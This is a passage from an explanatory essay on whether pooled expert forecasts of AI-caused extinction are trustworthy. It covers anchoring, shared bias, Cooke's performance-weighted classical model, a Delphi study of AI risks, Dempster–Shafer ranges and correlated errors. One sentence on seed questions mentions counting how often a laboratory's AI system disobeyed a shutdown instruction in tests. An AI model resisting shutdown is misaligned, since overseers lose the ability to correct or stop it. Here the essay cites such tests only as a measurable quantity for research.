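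The way a question is asked can also shift the estimates of a whole panel. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the XPT, surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, the institute showed people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for their estimates in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. titotal attributes most of the change to anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to numbers they have just seen or are used to. Experts may be less easily swayed than these members of the public. Still, at least one of the two medians must be wrong by a huge factor, and surveying more people would not have corrected it.

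One problem is that a probability has no obvious lower limit above zero. As titotal notes, people who don't know the population of Tanzania can still rule out ten thousand and a billion, which limits how wrong they can be. But someone who guesses the chance of extinction can be wrong by a factor of a million without noticing anything odd about the answer.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that extinction estimates share an upward bias. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and then they work among others who believe it. In AI safety circles, a high p(doom) can be a sign of commitment. Forecasting as a hobby attracts people who already worry about extinction, and surveys of researchers can also be skewed by who chooses to reply. If election forecasters shared a bias towards incumbents, a few elections would expose it, but extinction forecasters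 have no such outcomes to correct them.

Other biases would lower the estimates. titotal mentions the tendency to expect the future to resemble the present, and the wish to avoid distressing information. One of the essay's readers asked why people who build AI for a living should be biased against it rather than in its favour, and argued that a belief common among those who study a subject is itself evidence. Unlike the replies about coins and Mars landings, this argument supports pooling, or at least paying attention to what many experts think. Narayanan and Kapoor's account of who enters the field weakens the argument, but they have not measured how large the effect is. The panel therefore probably has a shared bias, but nobody knows its size or even its direction.

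Agreement among experts can also grow without any new evidence. titotal imagines a prominent thinker who guesses 5% for some new threat. Others make their own estimates with that number in mind, so 5% becomes the moderate position. If the first guess had been 0.1%, that might have become the moderate position instead. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the XPT's published medians to influence later forecasters in the same way.

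### What disagreement shows

Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford and the author of the book *Prophecy* (2026), starts from the opposite observation, that the estimates disagree. She contrasts a group of nine forecasters who gave a 30.5% chance of an AI catastrophe killing most of humanity by 2200 with superforecasters who put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 well below 1%. In a passage that The Irish Times quotes, she writes that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless", and infers that we can learn little about the world from them. The two groups were judging different outcomes with deadlines a century apart, which explains part of the gap. But even experts who answer the same question about AI extinction differ enormously.

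Disagreement among estimates does not by itself make their average worthless, because averaging reduces random error. Véliz's inference therefore also needs the premise that the forecasters have no evidence, which Narayanan and Kapoor argue for. She also seems to stop short of concluding that all the estimates are equally uninformative, because she thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth.

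Véliz's second criticism would apply even to a well-informed panel. According to Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, she argues that predictions are often instruments of power and can bring about the events predicted. She told The Irish Times that panic over forecasts of doom raises the risk, because frightened people may hand power to those who promise safety. An estimate pooled from a hundred experts would presumably have more of this influence than one researcher's post on X, even if it were no more accurate.

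### Reasons that citizens can examine

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in a liberal democracy, the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Banning developers from releasing AI models for anyone to download and run, for example, would harm the people and companies that benefit from such models. In their view, the government should be able to explain the ban to those people and companies, and if its reason is a probability, the forecaster has to supply the explanation.

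Pooling makes an estimate harder to explain. One forecaster can set out an argument for 10%, but the median of a hundred answers may match nobody's reasoning, leaving a minister with no argument to question. Narayanan and Kapoor praise the XPT for publishing its participants' reasons alongside the numbers. They say policymakers should ignore surveys that only ask many researchers for a figure and report the aggregate.

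Narayanan and Kapoor set limits on their claim in the new preface at AI as Normal Technology. They do not accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone, and they think that putting numbers on forecasts is generally good. Narayanan advises the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of experts by the Forecasting Research Institute, and considers it extremely valuable. The two also agreed with a pooled forecast from 2024, in which about 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance that AI would match people on certain graduate exams before 2040. Their only complaint was that exams reveal little about what AI will do to society. They object to pooling only where they think the forecasters have no relevant knowledge to combine.

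The Metaculus manager sees less of a divide between extinction and other unusual events. On 15 December 2021, the pooled forecast of a hundred Metaculus forecasters gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. It was 45% on 28 January and jumped to 70% on 11 February, while commentators still disagreed. Russia invaded on 24 February. This directly supports pooling, because the combined forecast reduced confusing news to one number that moved the right way, but it is a single success, chosen after the outcome was known. The forecasters also had troop movements and official statements to interpret, and they knew that they would soon find out whether they were right. Nobody has shown that a panel forecasting extinction from AI responds to news as sensibly.

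### Choosing a policy anyway

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject restrictions on AI development, which they call unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction. Readers at AI as Normal Technology objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that it is low or that restrictions would raise it. The essay recommends policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and one reader asked why the policies should not also have to help if the risk is high.

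The two authors had partly anticipated this. In a note to the essay, they say that they find the reasons for thinking the estimates too low less persuasive, and that in any case the burden of evidence falls on people who want to restrict others' freedom because of a high estimate. Placing the burden there does not show that the risk is small, and people who think AI companies are endangering everyone else without consent could place it on the companies instead. The readers were right that the argument against trusting a pooled estimate of 10% counts equally against trusting an estimate of nearly zero.

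Another reader argued, as defenders do, that any policy choice implies a rough probability, since preparing for one future often means being less ready for another. Narayanan and Kapoor answer by looking for policies that make sense over a wide range of probabilities. Cosmos Institute notes that governments prepare for pandemics without agreeing on a probability for the next one. They can fund several approaches at once, start with steps that are cheap and easy to reverse, and decide beforehand which observed harms would lead them to do more.

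With such policies, fewer decisions depend on a probability, though some still will. The essay *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, technology that humanity might not survive would justify urgent research and precautions. An official who accepts this does not need to know whether that chance is 5% or 30%, but still has to judge whether it is above 1%. The exact figure matters more for large, expensive measures. With eight billion people alive, a 1% risk of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, and a 0.01% risk means 800,000.

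An official with an accurate estimate may still not know what to do. Harford describes a maker of mainframe computers whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but gave little thought to whether people would buy it in mainframes, laptops or game consoles. Similarly, a government with a perfect estimate of extinction risk would still need to know what might cause the disaster and which measures would help.

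Both points about policy support using a rough probability, but neither is a reason to get it from a panel. The official deciding whether the risk exceeds 1% could ask a hundred experts, ask one, or rely on instinct. Alexander defends pooling only by remarking that the wisdom of crowds works very well, and most of the evidence for that comes from questions the crowd knew something about.

Supporters and critics of pooling disagree mainly about whether experts on AI know anything useful about extinction. Alexander thinks people such as the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio know more than most or have thought about the question for longer, and that their estimates reflect some of this. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that these experts' hunches about extinction are no more credible than anyone else's. They accept that a forecaster who has correctly predicted AI's progress is likely to predict more of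 it well, so experts' track records on those nearer questions can show whether they know something others do not.

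## The case for weighting tested experts or reporting a range

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, thought that experts should take a test before anyone pools their answers. In the late 1980s he devised the classical model, which gives more weight to experts who do well on questions with known answers. *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, by Hanea and Nane, describes it as the best-known method of its kind. Andrew Lohn, a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, objects to the plain average for a different reason. He thinks a single probability hides how much an expert doesn't know, and he wants experts to report their ignorance separately.

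### How the classical model works

The analyst begins with about ten seed questions from the experts' own field. The analyst knows the answers, or soon will, but the experts do not. Each question asks for a quantity, such as the height of a flood. Each expert gives three figures, which the true value should have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These figures divide the possible values into four intervals. If an expert judges uncertainty well, about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values should fall into them.

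The calibration score measures how closely the results match those shares. Let N be the number of seed questions, pᵢ the expected share of true values in interval i, and sᵢ the actual share. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, first calculates the discrepancy between them,

r = 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ),

where the sum covers the four intervals and an empty interval adds nothing. The score is then

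Cal = P(χ² ≥ r),

where χ² is a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom, the standard distribution for discrepancies of this kind. In words, Cal is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck. A score near 1 is good, and a score near 0 means that luck can hardly explain the expert's misses.

An expert could earn a good calibration score with very wide intervals that say little. The information score therefore rewards narrow ones:

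Inf = (1/N) × Σ I(fₖ | gₖ).

fₖ is the expert's distribution for question k, and gₖ is a flat distribution over a range wide enough to include every expert's answers. The quantity I measures how much more concentrated fₖ is than gₖ. For an expert who gives three figures, it equals Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/wᵢ), where wᵢ is the fraction of the range that interval i covers.

Each expert's weight is proportional to Cal × Inf, except that an expert whose calibration score is below a cut-off gets no weight. The analyst picks the cut-off that gives the pooled answers the best combined score on the seed questions. Without a cut-off, experts could sometimes raise their weight by misstating their beliefs. In practice, calibration affects the weights far more than information does, because calibration scores often differ by a factor of thousands within a panel, while information scores differ by much less.

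Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl, the three engineers who put the chance of a dam failing at 10%, 20% and 60%, answer ten seed questions, each on a scale from 0 to 100. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose they always give 50 as their middle figure. Ana's outer figures are always 20 and 80, Ben's are 35 and 65, and Carl's are 45 and 55.

| Engineer | True values in the four intervals | Calibration score | Information score | Weight | Estimate for the dam |
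|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 0.683 | 0.226 | 38% | 10% |
| Ben | 2, 3, 4, 1 | 0.314 | 0.794 | 62% | 20% |
| Carl | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.758 | 0% | 60% |

For Ana, r = 20 × [0.1 ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.45)], or about 1.50, and a chi-square variable exceeds that with probability 0.683. Her information score is 0.1 ln(0.05/0.20) + 0.9 ln(0.45/0.30), or 0.226. Carl expected nine of the ten true values to fall between his outer figures, but only four did, so with a cut-off of 0.05 he gets no weight. Ben gets more weight than Ana because his intervals were half as wide and his calibration was still acceptable. The weighted estimate for the dam is about 16%, while the plain average is 30%.

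However, a single question can change the weights substantially. If one more true value had been above Ben's interval instead of inside it, his calibration score would have fallen from 0.31 to 0.10 and his weight from 62% to 34%. The estimate for the dam would then have been 13%.

### The volcano on Montserrat

Volcanologists took up Cooke's classical model after a crisis on the Caribbean island of Guadeloupe. In 1976 the volcano there showed signs of erupting and the authorities evacuated many people for several months, but the expected eruption never came. Aspinall (2006), in *Structured Elicitation of Expert Judgment for Probabilistic Hazard and Risk Assessment*, recounts that the scientists quarrelled in public and lost much of their credibility. In 1994 he and a colleague proposed that volcanologists use the classical model in the next crisis.

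The next crisis came in July 1995, when the Soufrière Hills volcano on nearby Montserrat began erupting. The island's population fell from about 12,000 before the eruption to just over 4,000 in 2014. After a flow of hot gas and ash killed nineteen people in June 1997, a panel of scientists began regular risk assessments, usually every six months. Each time, they considered 10 to 30 scenarios, such as a large explosion or the collapse of the lava dome, and used the classical model to pool their probabilities for the year ahead.

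Aspinall and Wadge (2015), in *Risk assessment case history*, checked 110 of these probabilities against what the volcano did. They used the Brier Skill Score, which compares a forecast's Brier score with that of a simple baseline. In the version that Aspinall (2013) describes in *Expert Elicitation Case Histories*, the baseline is always the event's long-run frequency, and a forecast that beats it scores above zero. Of the 75 forecasts on which lives depended, 83% scored above zero, and the volcano had killed nobody since June 1997.

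This is good evidence that the panel knew something about the volcano. It is weaker evidence that the weighting helped, because the panel's forecasts were compared with an uninformed forecast, not with a plain average of the same scientists' estimates. It is also unknown how many lives the forecasts saved. Aspinall and Wadge could link few of the authorities' decisions directly to the panel's advice, although most were in line with it.

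### Do the weights beat a plain average?

Researchers need to compare the two methods on questions that were not used to set the weights. They usually can't use the quantities that the panel was hired to estimate, because those remain unknown. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, therefore split the seed questions. If a study had ten, they calculated weights from eight, tested the pooled answers on the other two, and repeated this for all 45 ways of choosing the eight.

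They applied the test to 33 studies conducted between 2006 and 2015, on subjects from airport safety to invasive carp in Lake Erie. The weighted pool had a better combined score than the equally weighted one in 26 of them. If the methods were equally good, a result at least that lopsided would occur about one time in a thousand. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) extended the collection to 49 studies and 516 experts, and the weighted pool scored better in 42 of the studies. The newer studies include one on geopolitics and one on political violence, so the evidence extends beyond engineering and natural science.

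The combined score multiplies calibration by information, and the performance-weighted pools scored higher because they were more informative. In the 49 studies, the average calibration score was 0.54 for equal weights and 0.43 for performance weights. The weighted pools gave narrower but somewhat less trustworthy uncertainty ranges. An engineer choosing the height of a sea wall may welcome that trade-off, but it looks less attractive for extinction, where critics suspect that experts claim to know more than they do.

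There is some evidence that the weights also improve single best guesses. Colson and Cooke cite an analysis by Eggstaff and colleagues of 62 studies, mostly older ones. In 74% of the analysis's 75 million test predictions, the weighted pool's median was closer to the truth than the equally weighted pool's median.

Cooke's case also depends on experts differing in lasting ways, not just by luck. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling the answers to each question among the members of a panel, 1,000 times for each study. If experts differed only by luck, real panels would look like shuffled ones. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than in 95% of its shuffled versions. Luck alone would produce two or three such studies. Some experts are better than others at judging their own uncertainty, but most are poor at it. Only 133 of the 516 experts had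 calibration scores above 0.05.

### Why equal weights are hard to beat

An analyst who knows that some experts are better still has to estimate how much weight to give each. Weighting by test results helps when the test detects real differences and hurts when it mostly picks up noise. When two unbiased experts are equally good and their errors are unrelated, equal weights halve the expected squared error. If a short test wrongly suggests weights of 80% and 20%, the error falls only to 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 of a single expert's, which is 36% higher than with equal weights. But if one expert's squared errors really are four times as large as the other's on average, giving the better expert 80% of the weight makes the pool's expected squared error 36% lower than equal weights would.

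Ten or fifteen seed questions leave a lot of noise in the experts' weights. In a 2018 study of melting ice sheets, 20 experts answered 16 seed questions. Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights from every possible set of 13. Only eight experts ever received any weight, and for seven of them it ranged from 0 to 100%, depending on which three questions were left out.

Robert Clemen, whose 1989 review found that simple averages often do about as well as elaborate schemes, was the first to ask whether Cooke's weights would work on new questions. He removed one seed question at a time from 14 studies and found that the weighted pool did better than the simple average in nine, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng ran similar tests and found that performance weights did significantly better in a first set of 28 studies, but they found no significant difference when they extended the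 set to 40.

Colson and Cooke reply that removing one question at a time biases the test against weighting. Suppose a coin has come up heads and tails equally often, and one expert gives heads an 80% chance while another gives it 20%. The experts deserve equal weight, so the pooled probability of heads is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the first expert looks four times as good as the second, and the pooled probability of tails falls to 32%. The analyst then scores the pool on the tail that was removed. Removing a head has the opposite effect, so the weighted pool does badly every time. This criticism is sound and weakens the evidence from these tests against weighting.

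Even on Colson and Cooke's own test, equal weights did better in 7 of the 33 studies. Weighting did worst in a study of surgical procedures, where the weighted pool easily beat the equal one on the questions used to set its weights but had less than half the equal pool's combined score on held-out questions. Aspinall, who favours the classical model, also cites a review by Clemen and Winkler in which simple rules for combining answers generally did better than complex ones.

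The gain from weighting depends heavily on how well calibrated the panel's best expert is, because weighting can favor a good expert only if the panel has one. Cooke and colleagues found that when the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5, the weighted pool's combined score on held-out questions was typically about 2.1 times that of the equal pool. When no expert scored that well, the weighted pool's score was only about 1.2 times as high.

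### What could serve as seed questions for extinction?

Aspinall says seed questions should closely resemble the questions the panel will answer. For a volcano, scientists can use past eruptions and measurements elsewhere. Human extinction has no past cases, so the seed questions would have to be about something else.

To find seed questions, Cooke and colleagues advise the analyst to think of expert judgement as a substitute for an experiment that is possible in principle but not in practice. Describing that experiment often brings to mind similar ones that someone has already done but not yet published. For AI, a laboratory might know how often its newest system disobeyed an instruction to shut down in a test, or how much it helped novices plan a difficult biology experiment. Experts could estimate those figures before the laboratory released them. For pandemics, the seed questions could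 include how many accidental infections occurred in high-security laboratories last year.

Test questions about AI systems or laboratory safety would reveal which experts are badly overconfident on those subjects, and a panel might reasonably give those experts less weight. The questions would not test the rest of the reasoning behind an extinction estimate, such as whether governments would react in time or whether some people would survive. Nobody has shown that experts who answer such questions accurately also estimate the risk of extinction accurately.

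The calibration score is also poorly suited to extinction forecasts. It checks whether about one true value in ten falls outside an expert's outer figures. An expert can pass that test and still be unable to tell a 1% chance from a 0.01% chance, the sort of difference that matters most for extinction. Ten seed questions, or even a hundred, can't reveal much about skill with such small probabilities.

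A study of this kind would also take a lot of work, usually between one month and one year of a person's time by Aspinall's estimate. Cooke and colleagues say that agreeing on the seed questions for the ice-sheet study took longer than creating them. They warn against sending a questionnaire to many experts and hoping that enough reply. Most published estimates of AI risk come from surveys or public remarks, neither of which Cooke would treat as structured expert judgement.

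### The Delphi method and the MIT study

The Delphi method is designed to improve experts' answers through discussion instead of testing. Experts answer the same questions in several rounds without meeting. After each round, the organisers show them the spread of answers and the reasons given, without names, and they can revise their answers. Anonymity is meant to let a junior researcher disagree with a famous one without embarrassment.

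In June 2026, Saeri, Graham and colleagues, a team from MIT and the University of Queensland, published *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a large Delphi study. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and asked about 24 risks, including cyberattacks, false information and AI systems that pursue unintended goals. The rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. Experts gave probabilities only for risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

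For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it could cause by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars in losses or the global collapse of democracy. Dividing the points let experts express uncertainty. Aspinall criticises early Delphi studies for collecting only a single best guess from each expert, with no indication of how sure they were.

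The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if governments and companies carry on as they are. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. If governments and companies make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, that figure falls to 12%, but none of the 24 falls below 5%.

Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported the highest figure as a one-in-five chance that AI would either acquire dangerous weapons capabilities or do enough damage to kill millions of people. The panel's figure also covers a financial disaster in which nobody dies, so it is not a probability of mass death, let alone extinction. One expert may have been thinking of a pandemic while another was thinking of a stock market crash.

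Saeri and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4% for the highest figure. This shows roughly how much the average might change with a different group of similar experts, not where the true risk probably lies. A bias shared by such experts would shift the whole interval, and the team acknowledges that people who volunteer for a survey of AI risk may be more worried than other experts. Some participants nominated themselves through a public form. Of the 826 people the team invited directly or through colleagues, 20% took part.

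### What agreement after several rounds shows

Experts' answers may move closer together over the rounds of a Delphi study because the experts have cleared up a misunderstanding. If half the panel thought "catastrophic" meant a million deaths and the other half thought it meant extinction, they would discover the confusion by reading each other's reasons. If the panel still agrees after exchanging reasons, that also shows that nobody gave an argument strong enough to split it.

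Better individual scores after discussion are only weak evidence that the panel is right, because the pooled estimate may not have changed. Suppose three experts give an event probabilities of 20%, 50% and 80%, and after reading each other's reasons they say 40%, 50% and 60%. If the event happens, their average Brier score improves from 0.31 to about 0.26. The pooled estimate, which is the average of their answers, is 50% in both rounds, so its score stays at 0.25. Discussion improves the pooled estimate only if it moves the average towards the truth, which requires the better-informed experts to persuade the others more than the others persuade them.

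Answers can also converge for reasons unrelated to evidence. An anonymous expert can still see from a chart that most people chose a lower number, and may lower their own to match. If people with unusual views are more likely to drop out, the spread will shrink without anyone changing their mind. About a fifth of the MIT panel left before the end. In later rounds the survey filled in each person's earlier answers to save time, which may instead have reduced convergence by encouraging people to keep them.

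The MIT study reports no consensus on the probability of catastrophe. The team set a strict test for agreement on who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for dealing with it. More than 60% of answers had to be at the median, and at least 90% within one point of it on a five-point scale. Experts often met this test when naming the most vulnerable groups, but the team applied no such test to the probabilities. Saeri and colleagues say that experts differed most over how likely the worst outcomes were. They think the Delphi method exposes such disagreements without resolving them.

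Reporting the range of estimates may be the most useful thing a panel can do. In a 2010 *Nature* article, summarised in *The Cooke Method* in *Resources*, Aspinall argued that trying to force a consensus on a complex question can be counterproductive, and that it is better to measure the uncertainty and account for it in the decision. A Delphi panel could also answer seed questions, so that readers would know which members did well. The MIT team chose specialists in AI risk because general forecasters lack the knowledge to compare 24 technical risks. The team accepts that its panel's probabilities may be less well calibrated as a result.

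### Ranges and ignorance

The simplest alternative to a pooled number is to report the spread of the experts' answers. Hubinger, Hinton and Turner's estimates, for example, run from 10% to about 33%. Such a range can widen but never narrow as more people join the panel, and a single extreme answer can stretch it almost to 100%. Researchers can report the middle half of the answers instead, but that range describes how much experts differ rather than how little they know, because experts who share a mistake may agree closely.

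An individual expert can also give a range, known as an imprecise probability. In the earlier example of the urn with red and white balls, an expert may be sure that extinction by 2036 is more likely than drawing a red ball when 1 of 100 balls is red, but less likely when 30 are. For numbers of red balls in between, they can't say which is more likely. Their probability is then between 1% and 30%, and asking for a single number would make them invent one.

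Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes a more elaborate tool from a mathematical framework called Dempster–Shafer theory. He begins with the example of a six-sided die. Someone has seen only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so the person's Belief that a star will come up is 1/6. Up to four sides could have stars, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. Someone who assumed that the hidden sides were like the visible ones would put the probability at 1/3. The gap between Belief and Plausibility comes entirely from ignorance of the other three sides, and it would close if the person saw them.

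Lohn would have experts divide 100% among evidence that a catastrophe will happen, evidence that it will not, and ignorance. Belief is the share for catastrophe, and Plausibility is that share plus ignorance. He calculates a probability by dividing the evidence for catastrophe by all the evidence on either side. An expert with 25% for, 75% against and no ignorance gets a probability of 25%, and so does an expert with 0.1% for, 0.3% against and 99.6% ignorance. A survey that asked only for a probability would record the same answer from both, although the first thinks the question is nearly settled and the second has almost no idea.

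The same arithmetic suggests a new explanation for some disagreements. In an earlier study of AI risk, a group of sceptics put the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% and a group of worried experts put it at 25%. Lohn shows that both groups could have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.05%, and disagree only about how much evidence there is against it. He doubts that this describes those two groups, because the worried experts gave arguments for catastrophe that the sceptics did not accept.

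His formula for probability can give strange results. If an expert has 15% evidence for catastrophe, none against and 85% ignorance, the formula gives a probability of 100%, because all the evidence points one way. Few people in that position would call catastrophe certain. The formula makes sense only when there is evidence on both sides.

### Combining two experts

Lohn's main example has two experts who are 15% and 20% confident in a catastrophe. Suppose each treats the rest, 85% and 80%, as evidence that it won't happen. Multiplying the shares shows where they agree:

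- both for catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03
- both against: 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68
- in conflict: 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29

There are several rules for dealing with the conflict. Yager's rule counts the 29% conflict as ignorance, so Belief is 3% and Plausibility is 3% + 29% = 32%. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest, which gives 0.03/0.71, or about 4%, for both Belief and Plausibility. That is lower than either expert's own figure because the rule treats the two estimates as separate sources of evidence that catastrophe is unlikely.

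The experts may instead mean that they have some evidence for catastrophe and know nothing about the rest. Then their evidence does not conflict. The combined ignorance is 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, so Belief rises to 32% and Plausibility is 100%. An analyst could also treat each expert as only 30% reliable, which cuts the evidence on both sides to 30% of its original weight and counts everything else as ignorance.

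| Meaning of the remaining 85% and 80% | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence against catastrophe | Dempster | 4% | 4% |
| Evidence against catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Evidence against, but experts only 30% reliable | Dempster | 8% | 58% |
| Evidence against, but experts only 30% reliable | Yager | 8% | 59% |

The two experts' original numbers are the same in every row. The table supports Lohn's complaint that a bare probability is ambiguous, since an analyst can't tell from it which row to use. It also shows how much the result depends on choices the analyst has to make afterwards. Lohn admits that the rules can give different and sometimes paradoxical answers and calls this an important shortcoming.

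Both rules also assume that each expert brings independent evidence, and the errors from this assumption grow quickly with panel size. If twenty experts each had 15% confidence in a claim and left the other 85% uncommitted, their combined Belief would be 1 − 0.85²⁰, or 96%. If they counted the 85% as evidence against the claim, Dempster's rule would put their combined Belief far below one in a trillion. Neither result would make sense if all twenty had read the same articles. For experts who interpret the same evidence differently, Lohn recommends a kind of average.

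Cooke would reject this approach, because he and his colleagues hold that analysts should represent uncertainty as subjective probability. They list imprecision and degrees of possibility among the substitutes to avoid. Their method has a practical advantage, because seed questions can show that an expert's probabilities are wrong. It is harder to see how to show that an expert has claimed too much ignorance. Lohn agrees that Belief and Plausibility may be less accurate than probabilities, and says his main aim is to help people think and communicate clearly about risk.

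### Acting on a range

A range can be enough for officials to make a decision, despite the objection that it does not tell them what to do. Suppose an official thinks the chance of a disaster is between 3% and 32%, the figures from Yager's rule. (Lohn warns that Belief and Plausibility are not always limits on a probability, but they can serve as limits here.) The safeguard from the earlier example costs 1 billion pounds and prevents a loss of 100 billion, so it is worth buying at any chance above 1%. The official should therefore buy it whatever the true chance within that range.

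If the safeguard costs 10 billion, it is worth buying only if the chance is above 10%, so the official needs a rule for choosing which figure to use. A cautious official could use the highest, 32%, and buy the safeguard, while one who wants firm evidence before spending public money could use the lowest, 3%, and refuse.

Another rule is to minimise the largest possible regret. If the chance is really 3%, the expected loss is 3 billion, so an official who pays 10 billion has spent 7 billion too much. If it is really 32%, an official who refuses saves 10 billion but accepts an expected loss of 32 billion, and is 22 billion worse off. The rule therefore favours buying. For a choice of this kind, it always gives the same answer as using the midpoint of the range, here 17.5%.

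The objection is therefore partly right. Each rule leads the official to act as if the probability were a single number, whether 3%, 17.5% or 32%. But the range shows that the decision depends on how cautious the official wants to be, which is a question for politicians and voters more than for experts on AI. An official who saw only the 4% from Dempster's rule would have refused the safeguard without learning that another reading of the same two experts' estimates goes as high as 32%.

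Even with a single probability, people need a rule for deciding how much risk to tolerate. The scientists on Montserrat could tell people their chance of being killed by the volcano in the next year, but Aspinall and Wadge note that nobody had established how much volcanic risk was tolerable, there or anywhere else. Saeri and colleagues say that a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years would be intolerable under many risk management frameworks. But they also describe 10% as a convenient reference level and warn that small changes to their definitions of harm could move some risks across it.

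Very wide ranges cause more trouble. If Plausibility is 100%, an official who always uses the highest figure would accept any sacrifice up to the full value of the loss. The rule also gives no clear answer when the safeguard could itself cause a disaster. If restrictions on AI development could increase the risk of extinction, as Narayanan and Kapoor think, the worst outcome could follow from either imposing them or not. Lohn expects that high Plausibility figures may lead governments to act more aggressively, but he offers no rule for how far they should go. He recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities and also ask how strong the evidence for a catastrophe is and, separately, how strong the evidence against it is.

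## How many independent opinions a panel contains

The rules Lohn used for combining evidence treat every expert as an independent source, which is why twenty people who were each 15% confident produced a combined confidence of 96%. But ten experts who trained together, read the same papers and talk to one another may provide only as much information as two or three who have never met. How much information is lost depends on how strongly the experts' errors are correlated, meaning how much they tend to err in the same direction on the same question.

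### The arithmetic of correlated errors

The twenty-five doctors who estimated from memory how many patients come back within a month shared a bias, but the earlier formula assumed that the rest of their errors were unrelated. Those remaining errors may be related too. If most of the doctors worked on the same ward through a bad winter, they may all overestimate returns for chest infections and underestimate them for another illness. Such errors vary by illness, so they are not a constant bias, but the doctors still share them on any one illness.

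Let r be the correlation between two doctors' random errors. It is 0 when one doctor's error gives no clue to another's, and 1 when the errors always rise and fall together. As before, b is the shared bias, s is the typical size of one doctor's random error, and n is the number of doctors. The variance of the average of n random errors is

(1/n²) × [n s² + n(n − 1) r s²].

The first term in the brackets comes from the doctors' individual errors. The second comes from the n(n − 1) ways of pairing one doctor with another, each of which contributes r s². Simplifying this and adding the bias, we get the expected squared error of the average:

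b² + s²[r + (1 − r)/n].

As the panel grows, (1 − r)/n shrinks towards zero but r does not change. With a bias of 10 points, random errors of 20 and a correlation of 0.3 between those errors, the average of 25 doctors typically misses by about 15 points, and so does the average of a thousand. If the random errors were unrelated, the average of 25 doctors would typically miss by about 11 points.

We can also ask how many fully independent doctors would do as well, leaving the shared bias aside. The average of m independent doctors has a variance of s²/m. Setting this equal to s²[r + (1 − r)/n] and solving for m gives

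effective number of opinions = n/[1 + (n − 1)r].

With r = 0.3, ten experts count as 2.7 and a thousand count as 3.3. However many people join, the number never exceeds 1/r.

| Correlation between errors | 10 experts count as | 100 experts count as | 1,000 experts count as | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
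| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of correlated sources is worth only as much to a decision maker as a smaller number of independent ones. They called the upper limits on that number "remarkably low". Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, trace the formula for the equivalent number to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling.

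The formula assumes that all the experts are equally accurate and that every pair is equally correlated. Real panels are less uniform, so organisers can gain more by adding experts who differ from those they already have. With r = 0.3, an eleventh expert who resembles the first ten raises the effective number only from 2.70 to 2.75. Adding instead a second group of ten, correlated among themselves but not with the first group, would double the effective number to 5.4.

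The value of r depends on who the forecasters are and what they forecast. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, cites earlier research that puts r at 0.1 to 0.3 for members of human crowds, so even a huge crowd would count as only three to ten independent people. Spiro then tested three older language models from rival companies on 568 Metaculus questions with known answers and found an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula, the three models count as about 1.2 independent forecasters.

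That correlation is probably too high, because Spiro measured errors against outcomes of 0 or 1. Two forecasters who give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads will miss by the same amount, in the same direction, on every toss, though neither has made a mistake. Questions with numerical answers avoid this problem. Fortuna and Bertalanič asked 15 language models, most of them small, 529 questions about quantities that people can only estimate roughly, and collected about 2.5 million answers. Errors had a correlation of 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from different models. Thirty answers from one model therefore count as about 1.1 opinions, and thirty from different models would count as about 1.65.

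Nobody can work out r from the spread of a panel's answers to one question. The error the experts share moves all their answers together, so the variance among the answers is on average only s²(1 − r). A narrow spread can therefore mean either a small s or a large r.

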